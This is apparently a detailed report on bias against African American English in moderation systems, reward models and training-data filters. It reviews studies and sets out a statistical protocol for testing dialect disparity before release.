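The model trained on all of C4 had a loss of 5.53 on AAE tweets and 4.77 on White-aligned ones, so its perplexity was about 2.1 times as high on AAE. Filtering raised the loss for both dialects, but more for AAE. Because the models differed only in their training text, this is good evidence that filtering caused the extra increase for AAE. Part of that extra increase could come from having less training text of any kind, which may hurt a rare dialect most.

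A developer who relied on Perspective alone would also have seen a dialect gap in the toxicity of the models' output that human raters did not. Welbl and colleagues had the models continue each tweet 25 times. For the unfiltered model, Perspective rated at least one continuation toxic for 72% of AAE tweets and 59% of White-aligned ones. But human raters, who saw 100 samples for each model and dialect, gave the continuations almost the same average toxicity, 0.11 after AAE and 0.10 after White-aligned English.

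Loss can also mislead by understating the harm done by a filter that blocks some of a model's finished answers but leaves the model itself unchanged. Welbl and colleagues proved that if the filter passes at least a fraction ε of the model's output, the loss per token rises by at most −ln(ε)/n, where n is the length of the text in tokens. For 100-token answers and a filter that passes only 1% of them, the limit is 0.046. The filter could block nearly every answer in African American English (AAE) without noticeably changing the loss, so a developer has to check directly what it blocks.

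Newer chatbots don't always treat AAE as more dangerous. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested two open models and found that refusals became more common when users said they were Black but fell to nearly zero when the instructions were in AAE.

### Reward models

A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Its scores serve as rewards during the chatbot's training, so a reward model that misinterprets AAE could lead the chatbot to respond badly to it.

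In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used grammar and spelling rules to translate the prompts and answers into African American English (AAE). On average, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often in AAE, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. One model correctly scored a refusal higher when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but gave the higher score to an answer that disclosed a PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

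All 17 models also scored answers higher in SAE than in AAE. Awkward translations could explain this, since AAE speakers had rated the naturalness of text altered by the spelling rules at only 3 out of 5. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models scored SAE higher, nine scored AAE higher, and two showed no significant difference. Those texts were mostly tweets, which the models scored without a prompt, so this test was unlike the models' normal use.

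Yang (2026) also found mixed results in *The Dialect Tax*, which tested ten reward models on the same reasoning problems and answers in both dialects, using problems that AAE speakers had rewritten. Eight models showed a significant preference overall, but scores favoured SAE for problems about algorithms and AAE for logic and planning, and the differences were small. The evidence that reward models handle AAE prompts less accurately is therefore stronger than the evidence that they consistently penalise AAE.

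Mire and colleagues found that the reward models scored SAE answers higher even when the prompt was in AAE. This isn't necessarily harmful, since a user may want a chatbot to understand AAE without imitating it. They cite a study in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that used AAE less trustworthy than one that used SAE. Neither Mire and colleagues nor Yang trained a chatbot with the reward models they tested, so the effect on a finished chatbot is an inference.

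### A possible feedback loop

These biases could reinforce one another. Filters remove AAE from the training text, and a model trained on what is left predicts AAE less well. A company might then use that model to moderate posts or select training text for the next one. If the model misclassifies AAE as abuse or poor writing, the next model's training text will contain even less of it.

Researchers have measured how much African American English (AAE) filters remove from open collections of training text, though with an unreliable detector. An experiment by Welbl and colleagues supports the claim that filtering makes models worse at predicting AAE. Current models still predict AAE less well than standard English. Yang tested nine models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families on matching problems written in both, and all nine had a higher loss on the AAE versions. The average gap was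 0.56, which makes perplexity about 1.75 times as high.

Yang did not train any models and so can't say whether a shortage of AAE caused the gap. AAE spelling varies a lot, which could make it harder to predict even with plenty of examples. The amount of AAE in training text may also be large even if its share is small. The detector labeled 3.1 million of the 2.5 billion documents in Dolma as AAE, and even if most of those labels were wrong, a model could learn a good deal from the remaining documents.

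It is less clear that a model that predicts AAE poorly also moderates it poorly. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that models trained on more heavily filtered text were worse at identifying toxicity, and that models trained with the least toxic pages removed did best. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) also provides evidence against heavy filtering. Adding text from the forum 4chan to clean training data, up to a point, made the finished model easier to steer away from toxic output. Neither finding is about dialect in particular.

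*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six open language models gave different sentiment labels to the AAE and SAE versions of the same tweet in 15% to 53% of cases. All six also assigned a higher probability to an SAE continuation than to an AAE one, even after AAE text. However, another language model wrote the SAE versions, and text written by one model may be easier for another to predict.

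Models also judged AAE tweets more negatively in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), especially when an SAE version appeared next to the AAE one. The bias was smaller when models judged a tweet by itself, as a moderator normally does. No model in these tests was asked whether to remove a post. The paired audit of OpenAI's moderation service did measure flags, but it found that the service flagged toxic AAE slightly less often than it should have, and it couldn't connect that to the service's training text.

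Language models already help to choose training text. For the FineWeb-Edu dataset, Llama 3 rated pages for educational value, and its ratings were used to train the filter. Few textbooks or encyclopedia articles use AAE, so the dialect's tiny share of that collection doesn't prove that Llama 3 misjudged it. None of these studies measured the whole feedback loop, which would require training a model on text that an earlier model had selected, then testing whether the new model treats AAE worse.

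## How to test for dialect disparity before release

A platform can measure a dialect disparity without knowing whether the labels, the training text or the threshold caused it. It needs harmless and harmful posts in each dialect, people who can reliably tell them apart, and the moderation system as it will run on live posts. A full test has six steps:

1. Choose the dialects to compare and fix the system's settings, including its thresholds.
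2. Decide how large a disparity would block the release, and how many posts it takes to detect one of that size.
3. Gather harmless and harmful posts in each dialect.
4. Have people who speak each dialect write or label the posts.
5. Run the system and calculate its false positive rate and miss rate for each dialect, with a margin of error.
6. Apply the release rule, and repeat the test whenever the system changes.

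None of the audits described so far took all six steps. Kim and colleagues measured both error rates but had no AAE speaker check their prompts, and Hartmann and colleagues could not separate dialect from content.

### Dialects and settings

At minimum, a test should compare AAE with SAE. AAE varies by region and generation (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026, *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*), so posts from Los Angeles may not show how a system treats speakers in Atlanta. Other dialects are worth adding too, since one of the image filters that Kim and colleagues tested flagged harmless Chicano English even more often than harmless AAE. Including a dialect spoken mostly by white people would help show whether a system penalises AAE in particular or anything that departs from SAE.

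The gap in flags depends on the threshold. Ghimire built an interactive tool that lets users move the threshold and see how a seemingly neutral rule turns a gap in scores into unequal treatment. A platform that hides posts at one score and removes them at a higher one should test at both, and a website that buys a moderation service should test at the threshold it has chosen. If the moderator is a language model, its written policy and instructions are also settings.

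### Finding and labelling the posts

The most realistic test posts are recent ones from the platform itself, but testers have to find the ones written in AAE. An automatic detector can search millions of posts, but its mistakes distort the result. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) shows that estimates of error rates by group are biased when software infers who belongs to which group. Suppose a system wrongly flags 12% of harmless AAE posts and 6% of harmless SAE posts, and half the posts that a detector labels AAE are actually SAE. The measured rate for AAE would be 9%, and the measured gap would shrink from six points to three. If the detector favoured posts with swearing, it could instead overstate the gap.

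Language models may be better at detecting AAE features. De Timmerman and colleagues had a linguist mark five grammatical features, including habitual "be" and missing forms of "to be", in 100 excerpts from interviews with AAE speakers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash found these features with an F1 of 0.91 when it reasoned before answering and at most 0.69 when it did not. An older classifier trained for the task reached 0.73. The excerpts were speech rather than posts, and only one linguist labeled them, so people who know AAE should still check a detector's results.

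Of the 100 excerpts from the same interviews, 37 contained none of the five features, so a test set with a dialect feature in every sentence would be unlike much of what AAE speakers say.

Platforms could adapt a test that Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) ran on natural posts in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, although they studied software that detects emotions. They scored 2.7 million tweets from Los Angeles for the density of AAE features and drew a sample of 875, about half of them high-density. Only African American annotators who spoke AAE decided which emotions the high-density tweets expressed. Among tweets that expressed no anger, SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, detected anger in 25% of the low-density tweets and 60% of the high-density ones.

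The choice of annotators probably doesn't explain that increase. The AAE speakers tended to see more anger in tweets than the other annotators did, so fewer of SpanEmo's detections would have counted as mistakes. Swearing might explain part of the increase, because the density score counted the n-word and compounds such as "random-ass". A platform should keep posts with swearing in its test, since AAE speakers write them, but it should also report the gap with those posts excluded.

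Dorn and colleagues had three AAE-speaking annotators, and about a quarter of the high-density tweets got a label from only one of them. A test used to decide whether to release a system needs several labels per post and a record of disagreements. The annotators should also apply the platform's policy, because a post can be rude and still be allowed.

Annotators and the system should have the same information. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used 300 posts containing one of three slurs, each post labelled by at least five members of the community that the slur targets. Annotators were told to assume that the post's author belonged to that community. A system that receives only the text lacks this information, so its output may not match the labels even if it interprets the words sensibly.

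The harmful posts should include threats and harassment written in AAE. Attacks on Black people, in any dialect, should go in a separate set, because a system may catch abuse by AAE speakers and still miss abuse aimed at them.

### A worked example

Suppose a platform tests its system on 1,000 harmless posts in each dialect. The system flags 120 of the AAE posts and 60 of the SAE posts, so the false positive rates are 12% and 6%, a gap of 6 percentage points.

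Another 2,000 posts would give a slightly different gap. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary from sample to sample:

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0127, or 1.27 points

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5 to 8.5 points. If the platform repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true gap. This interval excludes zero, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

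With 100 posts in each dialect and the same rates, the system would flag 12 AAE posts and 6 SAE posts. The interval would run from about −2 to 14 points. Because that range includes both no gap and a gap of 13 points, the platform would have learned very little. Reporting only "no significant difference" would make this result sound like evidence of equal treatment.

An overall error rate would not reveal the problem. Suppose the system wrongly flagged 12% of harmless AAE posts and 6% of harmless SAE posts. If AAE made up 5% of harmless posts on the platform, the overall rate would be 0.05 × 12% + 0.95 × 6% = 6.3%, only 0.3 percentage points above the rate for SAE.

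### The same message in two dialects

Tests on natural posts show how moderation affects speakers of each dialect, including the effects of their vocabulary and topics. A paired test isolates the effect of dialect by expressing the same message in each dialect.

Suppose the 2,000 posts in the example are instead 1,000 messages, each written in two dialects. The system flags 40 messages in both versions, 80 only in AAE and 20 only in SAE. The totals are still 120 and 60, but the interval narrows to about 4.1–7.9 points because differences between messages no longer add noise. Kim and colleagues analysed their pairs with McNemar's test, which uses only the messages whose result changed with the dialect, of which there are 100 in this example. If dialect had no effect, about 50 of these would be flagged only in AAE, and a split of 80 to 20 would be extremely unlikely. Engineers can also read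 the 100 pairs to see which words or constructions changed the decision.

The African American English version is difficult to write. Software can produce it by applying grammatical rules to Standard American English text, but De Timmerman and colleagues cite a study in which such rewrites lowered language models' scores on reasoning problems much less than rewrites by people did. A test that uses software rewrites could therefore underestimate a disparity.

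A language model may exaggerate the dialect instead. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black Americans rated how strongly they agreed that a text sounded like something a Black American would say. Ratings above zero meant agreement, and the average was 1.01 for text written by a GPT model and 0.39 for transcripts of real speech. The transcripts may have contained few dialect features, but a test set of AAE with unusually many dialect features would still give a misleading estimate of the disparity for ordinary posts. Kim and colleagues' typo control can't detect this problem.

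It is safer to start with posts that AAE speakers wrote and translate those into SAE. The AAE half of the test is then genuine, and any translation errors are in the SAE half.

### Translation drift

Translation drift is a change of meaning or tone during translation. If translation turns an angry AAE post into a polite SAE one, a moderation system could be right to treat the two posts differently, but the test would wrongly count the difference as dialect bias.

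*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* includes a check for drift in meaning during translation. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash translate 17,479 AAE tweets into SAE and then back into AAE. Anything lost in the SAE version should also be missing from the back-translation. Each language model under test then labeled all three versions as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers kept only the tweets whose original and back-translation got the same label from that model. For those tweets, any drift had probably not affected the model's decision. The researchers then calculated the share of those tweets that got the same label in AAE and SAE.

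The check also requires AAE speakers to judge the back-translation natural. Without this condition, a translator could return something close to SAE. The check would then keep mainly the tweets that the model labelled the same way in both dialects, which would hide the bias it was meant to isolate.

Drift explained little of the disagreement in that study. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave 81.4% of all tweets the same label in both dialects, and 82.7% of those that passed the check. For a version of DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 49.1% and 58.3%. Across the six models, 82% to 95% of the disagreement remained after tweets that failed the check were excluded.

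Drift could matter more in moderation, where softening one swear word may change a decision. The check would miss some drift, because a post could pass if the SAE version dropped a swear word and the translator put a typical one back into the AAE. The check also removes posts that a system labels inconsistently, and these may be the posts where its decisions depend most on the wording of the AAE. For both reasons, AAE speakers should also compare the versions directly. Three speakers did this for 2,000 of the tweets, and in 91% of cases all three agreed on whether the meaning had survived.

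Agreement between labels doesn't show whether a system flags African American English (AAE) too often or too rarely. A platform that uses the check should calculate its system's false positive and false negative rates, with and without the posts that fail the check.

Automatic translation is also least reliable for the harmful half of the test. Gemini's safety filter blocked ten tweets, mainly for sexual content or violent insults. Losing them hardly affects a study of sentiment, but a moderation test needs such posts, so people may have to translate them.

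### The same words with different meanings

A paired test changes the dialect while keeping the meaning. Contrast cases keep most of the words but change the meaning, which tests whether a system reacts to vocabulary alone.

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) groups 3,728 short texts into 29 tests, each covering one kind of hateful or harmless message. For example, "I hate immigrants" is paired with "I love immigrants." The tests also cover swearing without hatred, replies that quote hate speech to condemn it, and 81 harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. The four systems tested, including Perspective, classified between 18.5% and 39.5% of the reclaimed slurs correctly. Three of the four misclassified all 19 harmless uses of the n-word.

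Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a HateCheck test shows only that a system lacks one particular weakness. They also avoided language specific to any one community, so HateCheck can't replace a set of posts in African American English.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, built a broader testing protocol on the same idea. They argue that over-flagging and under-protection both occur because systems judge harm by what a message looks like rather than what it does. Under their protocol, native speakers must write or validate the test cases, which must include harmful messages without slurs or swearing so that a system can't pass by recognising words. Testers must report both error rates for every language or dialect, with the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups as a headline result.

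All three work for or advise Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in online conversations, and Sabadin is its founder and chief executive. They disclose an interest in having their argument accepted. They tested no Tuteliq product, and their experiments don't show that a system designed to recognise behaviour would do better. The weaknesses they found in other systems don't depend on that claim. They have released their code and the result for every case.

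They applied the protocol to five openly available systems in eleven languages. They tested English with HateCheck and the other ten languages with *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), a similar test set whose cases native speakers wrote or checked. Three of the systems were guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a message to or from an AI system is safe. For three of the languages, the table shows the share of harmless contrast cases that each system flagged, then the share of implicit hate that it missed. The Hindi cases were in the Latin alphabet, as people often write Hindi online.

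| System | English | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% / 60.7% | 4.3% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% / 42.1% | 43.9% / 51.7% | 57.7% / 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% / 15.0% | 43.4% / 49.7% | 22.7% / 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26.2% / 8.6% | 28.7% / 63.4% | 19.9% / 77.1% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% / 0.7% | 69.0% / 15.9% | 56.7% / 40.0% |

Sabadin and colleagues also measured how well each system ranked implicit hate above harmless contrast cases, and compared this with the accuracy of individual native speakers. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than people. In English, the best system, PolyGuard, scored 0.87 and people scored 0.99, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The human score overstates their accuracy, because HateCheck's makers had removed English cases on which annotators disagreed.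 The guard models were also at a disadvantage, because their developers built them to judge requests to chatbots.

The small guard model flagged 52% of harmless reclaimed slurs, so newer technology had not eliminated this error. The figure covers only English, because *Multilingual HateCheck* leaves out reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of its languages. With only 81 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 41% to 62%. Sabadin and colleagues treated English as one language, so they reported no separate error rate for AAE.

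### Why false positives alone can mislead

A system that flags nothing has a false positive rate of zero. The keyword list had that rate in Hindi because its Hindi entries were in a different alphabet from the posts. The three guard models had a milder form of the same problem. Each flagged fewer harmless cases in Hindi than in any other language but also missed the most hate in it, so Hindi speakers would have appeared to be the best treated if only false positives had been reported.

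Commercial systems can have the same flaw. SiftNinja, a moderation service that Röttger and colleagues tested, correctly classified 86.6% of harmless cases, far more than its three competitors did, but only 9% of hateful ones.

Reporting only the miss rate would be just as misleading. Chance and Chang found that a guard model called WildGuard had a very low miss rate, flagging nearly all of the hateful uses of slurs in their collection, but that it also flagged every reclaimed use.

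Platforms also need both rates to judge a fix. Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy of another guard model, ShieldGemma, stating that reclaimed language was not a violation. On average, this lowered the model's scores by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for hateful ones. The model became less likely to flag reclaimed slurs but more likely to miss attacks.

An upgrade can also improve average performance while widening a disparity. The large version of Qwen3Guard missed less implicit hate in English than the small one, but more in Arabic and Hindi. A platform that switches to a larger model therefore can't assume its earlier test result for AAE still holds.

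Testers can help explain a disparity by measuring how well the scores rank harmful posts above harmless ones in each dialect. If the ranking is equally good in AAE and SAE but harmless AAE posts get higher scores, more of those posts are wrongly flagged because their higher scores push them over the threshold. If the ranking is worse in AAE, no choice of threshold will make the system as accurate for AAE speakers.

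### Gaps that arise by chance

When a platform compares many dialects, random variation will produce a gap between the highest and lowest error rates even if the system treats every dialect equally. Sabadin and colleagues simulated a system with a true error rate of 10% in every dialect. The table gives the average gap in percentage points.

| Dialects compared | 100 posts each | 200 posts each | 400 posts each | 800 posts each |
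|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

With ten dialects and 100 posts in each, a perfectly fair system would typically appear to have a gap of about nine points between the highest and lowest rates. This problem does not affect a comparison the platform chose in advance, such as the AAE rate minus the SAE rate. That difference can be negative or positive, so its errors average out to zero.

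Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved that several common measures of disparity exaggerate it in this way, most of all when some groups are small. For the variance of error rates across groups, the expected result is

observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

The sampling variance of an error rate *p* measured on *n* posts is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For a 10% error rate and 100 posts, this is 0.0009, or a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so the measured rates would vary by about that much even if the true rates were all the same. Lum and colleagues correct the measure by subtracting this sampling variance.

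The bootstrap is the usual way to put an interval around such a measure. It draws new samples from the test data and recalculates the measure each time. Resampling adds a second source of random variation, so Lum and colleagues subtract that too. Uncorrected intervals can be badly wrong. In simulations by Sabadin and colleagues with ten dialects, intervals meant to contain the true gap 95% of the time did so only 64% to 76% of the time when the gap was 10 points, and never when it was zero.

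Sabadin and colleagues recommend a permutation test instead. The platform shuffles the system's results among the dialects thousands of times, keeping the number of posts in each the same, and recalculates the gap after each shuffle. The average of these gaps is the gap to expect by chance. For the small guard model, the largest gap between languages in missed hate was 57.1 points, compared with 22.7 expected by chance. With Hindi left out, its largest gap in wrongful flags was 9.9 points, less than the 11.6 expected by chance, so a ranking of the other ten languages by wrongful flags would have been meaningless.

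### How many posts

At an error rate of 10%, Sabadin and colleagues calculate that about 200 posts per dialect give an 80% chance of detecting that the system serves one dialect 10 points worse than the rest. Detecting a 5-point shortfall takes about 800. For a comparison of just two dialects, a standard formula gives similar numbers:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

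Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates, and 7.84 is the value for 80% power and a 95% confidence interval. Detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 20% takes about 200 posts per dialect, and between 10% and 15% about 680.

The platform needs this many posts for each error rate it compares. With 800 harmless and 800 harmful posts in each dialect, AAE and SAE, the total is 3,200. Separate results for reclaimed slurs or posts about racism would require more posts.

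Similar posts provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Sabadin and colleagues had about 140 cases of implicit hate in each language, but these came from only about 20 sentence templates. The gap they expected by chance was therefore 1.7 times what it would have been with independent cases, or about what they would expect with only 50 independent cases per language. A test of natural posts would have the same problem if fifty of them came from one author.

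Ordinary posts also require much larger samples than hard cases, because systems rarely flag them. By the formula, distinguishing false positive rates of 0.1% and 0.2% requires about 23,500 harmless posts per dialect. To avoid having people read them all, the platform could run the system on a large unlabelled collection. AAE speakers would then judge every flagged post, and a random sample of the others to estimate how many of those were harmless.

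### Setting the release rule

If the rule requires only that the test find no significant difference, a platform can pass by testing too few posts. The system in the worked example would fail with 1,000 posts per dialect but pass with 100, even though its error rates were the same.

A better rule limits the upper end of the interval. Suppose the platform will release the system only if the data rule out a gap of 3 points or more. The test with 100 posts now fails because its interval extends to 14 points, so the platform has a reason to collect more data. A system that really had a 6% false positive rate in both dialects would need about 1,000 harmless posts in each for an 80% chance of passing.

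The limit on the gap between dialects has to suit the system's usual error rate. A limit of three percentage points would be too loose for a system that wrongly flags 0.1% of SAE posts, because the system could wrongly flag AAE posts twenty times as often and still pass. Such a system also needs a limit on the ratio between the two rates. The rule should also cap each dialect's own error rates, or a platform could close the gap by treating SAE speakers worse. Equal error rates can conflict with other definitions of fairness, so the rule has to specify which measures it uses.

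The platform should write all of this down before it sees any results, including what it will do if the system fails. If it keeps retesting on new samples, an unfair system will eventually pass by luck. If engineers adjust the threshold until the gap disappears on the test posts, the result no longer predicts how the system will treat new posts. They need one set of posts for adjustments and another used only for the final decision. Sabadin and colleagues also recommend keeping test cases out of training data and replacing them regularly. HateCheck has been public for years, so newer models may have trained on its answers.

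## Reducing the disparity and what it costs

A developer whose system fails a dialect test can change the system's labels, training, instructions or threshold, or have people check more of its decisions. Researchers have tried several of these changes, mainly on small classifiers. Most measured reductions in wrongful flags are a few percentage points, and some changes let more abuse through or increased errors about another group.

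### Choosing the annotators

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues at Google and Jigsaw asked three groups of Americans to rate the same 25,500 news comments. One group was African American, another was LGBTQ, and a control group was neither.

African American annotators called comments toxic about as often as the control group did, but the groups disagreed about which ones. One comment complained that the Republican Party tolerates insults to Mexicans and Black people but "draws the line on white women". Everyone in the control group who rated it called it toxic, and none of the African American annotators did. The ratings were reversed for a comment noting that a killer was Black and the victims were white.

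The researchers then trained the same model on each group's labels. The table gives its AUC for ranking toxic texts above harmless ones.

| Test set | Control group's labels | African American labels | LGBTQ labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 90.3% | 91.4% | 86.9% |
| HateCheck | 74.6% | 70.9% | 79.2% |

Training on labels from African American annotators improved the model slightly on one test and made it worse on the other. It also made the model worse at telling toxic comments from harmless ones containing "gay" or "queer", so a change meant to help one group can harm another. The researchers did not select comments for dialect or require annotators to speak AAE, so the experiment is weak evidence about dialect disparity.

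*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) found that members of a group and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts about that group. Outsiders tended to rate posts about Black people as more toxic than Black annotators did. A model trained on group members' labels outperformed OpenAI's o4-mini by 5.5%, but it had an advantage because the test also used group members' labels as the correct answers. The posts came from ToxiGen, so this was not a test of AAE either.

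Developers usually settle such disagreements by majority vote, which discards the minority's view. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) kept every annotator's ratings and trained a model to predict how each individual would rate a new post. A platform using this method chooses the makeup of a "jury", such as how many members are Black. The system repeatedly draws annotators to match, predicts their ratings and combines the predictions into a verdict.

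Eighteen moderators of online communities tried the method. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as a large toxicity dataset would have supplied, and this changed 14% of the classifications. The 14% shows how much the choice of jury matters, but it doesn't measure how many errors the juries corrected. To use the method for dialect, a developer would need enough annotators who speak AAE and a record of who they are.

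### Correcting the labels automatically

New labels are expensive, so Zhou and colleagues tested automatic repairs to datasets that annotators had already labelled. Some repairs filter the training data, for example by dropping tweets that a simple model can classify from superficial cues. They found that this filtering did little to prevent biased behaviour. A filter can discard a friendly greeting that annotators labelled toxic, but it can't correct the label.

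They had more success with relabelling. They used GPT-3, an early large language model, to translate AAE tweets into the majority dialect. If a tweet was labelled toxic but a classifier judged its translation harmless, they changed the label to harmless. A model trained on the corrected labels associated AAE with toxicity less strongly.

Zhou and colleagues presented this as a proof of concept. Its weakness is translation drift. If the translator softens an insult, the method relabels real abuse as harmless, and the classifier trained on those labels learns to miss similar abuse.

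Using a newer language model to relabel the tweets instead could also produce biased labels. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models on the same 20 messages in both dialects, and 18 of them labeled the AAE versions toxic more often. The average increase was about 9 percentage points. Törnberg built the AAE versions from a list of dialect features, so the increase for ordinary posts could be smaller.

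Törnberg also warns that the usual check, comparing a model's labels with a small set of human labels, is unlikely to reveal the bias. The translation method partly avoids this problem because the classifier labels the Standard American English version.

Another of Törnberg's results suggests that developers correct the biases that are easiest to notice. All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with White names, but they rated the writer of a text in AAE as less hireable than the writer of its SAE version. Training against discrimination by name may explain the first result, but it evidently did not remove the bias against the dialect.

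### Balancing the training data

Kim and colleagues tested whether a filter needs more dialect in its training data. They retrained DistilBERT, the small language model behind the image-prompt filter NSFW-T, on prompts in SAE and five other dialects. They kept the total number of prompts fixed, varied the share in SAE, and trained ten models at each setting with different random starting points.

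Models trained only on SAE were 95% accurate on average, but their false positive rates in the other dialects differed from the SAE rate by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When 1% of the training prompts were in those dialects, the gap was 0.1 points. A rough calculation from the size of the dataset puts that 1% at about 40 prompts, or eight per dialect.

The researchers also tried to make better use of very scarce dialect data. A model normally learns from small batches of examples drawn at random. The researchers instead drew batches that contained, on average, equal numbers of harmless and toxic prompts from every dialect. In another version, they added a "worst-group objective", which trains the model to reduce its error on whichever group it currently handles worst. The table gives the results when 99.5% of the prompts were in SAE.

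| Training method | Average gap in false positive rate | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Random batches | 5.24 points | 84.6% |
| Balanced batches | 3.00 points | 90.8% |
| Balanced batches and worst-group objective | 2.93 points | 91.5% |

Kim and colleagues credit the improvement to balanced exposure, since the worst-group objective added almost nothing. Even the benefit of balanced batches is uncertain, because results varied greatly between runs. The standard deviation of the gap was 6.80 points with random batches and 5.56 with balanced ones. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the 2.24-point difference is

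√(6.80²/10 + 5.56²/10) ≈ 2.8 points

so chance could easily explain it. The much larger gap with no dialect at all is better evidence that exposure matters.

The task was also unusually easy. With balanced data the filter was almost 100% accurate, and the test prompts came from the same machine translator as the training prompts. Each translation kept the label of its SAE original, so no annotator could misread the dialect.

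Adding AAE to a dataset in which annotators have misread it would give the classifier more mistakes to learn. The Hatebase dataset, for example, needed more harmless AAE with correct labels, not more AAE in general. Iftimie and Zinn (2025), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, likewise found that simple repairs could reduce the disparity, but that how well the repairs worked depended heavily on how researchers had built the training set.

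### Hiding the dialect from the classifier

Xia and colleagues used adversarial training to try to stop a classifier from taking dialect into account at all. Their system has an encoder, which turns a tweet into numbers, and a classifier, which uses those numbers to predict whether the tweet is abusive. An adversary uses the same numbers to predict whether the tweet is in AAE.

The researchers first trained the encoder and classifier in the ordinary way. They then alternated between training the adversary to detect AAE and training the encoder to defeat it. In the second of these steps, the encoder and classifier minimise

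α × (error in detecting abuse) + (1 − α) × (distance of the adversary's guess from 50%)

A guess of 50% means the adversary can't tell the dialects apart. The weight α sets the balance between detecting abuse and hiding dialect, and Xia and colleagues chose 0.05.

In the mostly random dataset, the share of AAE tweets wrongly labelled abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, while overall accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3%. The method prevented about 15% of the wrongful flags on AAE tweets but made roughly one extra mistake per hundred tweets overall. The researchers did not report how much abuse in AAE the new classifier missed, so any loss of protection from abuse is unknown.

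With the Hatebase dataset, the method instead raised the share of harmless AAE tweets wrongly labeled "offensive" from 38.3% to 42.6%. That test set had too few harmless AAE tweets for a reliable estimate, but the rate also rose slightly, from 23.7% to 24.3%, on a separate sample of 20,000 AAE tweets assumed to be harmless. The small test set therefore probably doesn't fully explain the increase.

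The encoder never hid the dialect completely. The adversary's accuracy fell by 2 to 10 percentage points. Training past a certain point made the classifier much worse at detecting abuse.

Hiding the dialect from a system also removes a clue to whether a slur is reclaimed. Annotators rated AAE tweets less offensive when they knew the dialect, so a system may need to recognise AAE to treat its speakers fairly.

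### Giving a language model more context

A platform can change a language model's instructions without retraining it. The platform can also give the model information about a post's author, which helps GPT-4o recognise reclaimed slurs. *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation* reports that GPT-4o made more nuanced judgements when it had both images and text about the author's identity.

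The same information can also trigger the demographic biases that Davidson found, or help an abuser who uses a false profile picture. Even an instruction that doesn't mention the author can weaken protection, as Chance and Chang found when they told ShieldGemma to allow reclaimed language.

Showing moderation systems the surrounding conversation avoids guessing anyone's race, but it doesn't reliably improve their decisions. Suvarna and colleagues had GPT-4o write one comment to appear before each of their posts and one to appear after it. Existing moderation systems averaged 63.6% accuracy on the whole dataset and 59.6% on the posts with added conversation. People found some apparently harmless posts about Black people toxic when they saw the conversation, so context can reveal abuse as well as prevent wrongful flags.

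Researchers have also asked models to judge posts while playing a particular kind of reader. In *Personas with Attitudes* (2024), models playing Black readers rated some AAE posts as less toxic than models playing conservative readers did, and some blatantly racist posts as more toxic. The overall shifts were small and not conclusive in every setting. Jradi, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2026) found that such personas made models less confident but did not bring their hate speech labels closer to people's labels.

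### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold is the simplest fix because it leaves the classifier unchanged. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful posts in each dialect. The invented results below compare three policies.

| Threshold | Harmless AAE flagged | Harmless SAE flagged | Harmful AAE missed | Harmful SAE missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for everyone | 120 | 60 | 15 | 20 |
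| 90% for everyone | 30 | 10 | 45 | 50 |
| 80% for AAE, 70% for SAE | 60 | 60 | 30 | 20 |

Raising the threshold from 70% to 90% for everyone means that posts scoring in between are no longer flagged. Here those are 140 harmless posts and 60 harmful ones, because the classifier gives some harmless and harmful posts the same scores. Wrongful flags fall from 180 to 40, but missed abuse rises from 35 posts to 95.

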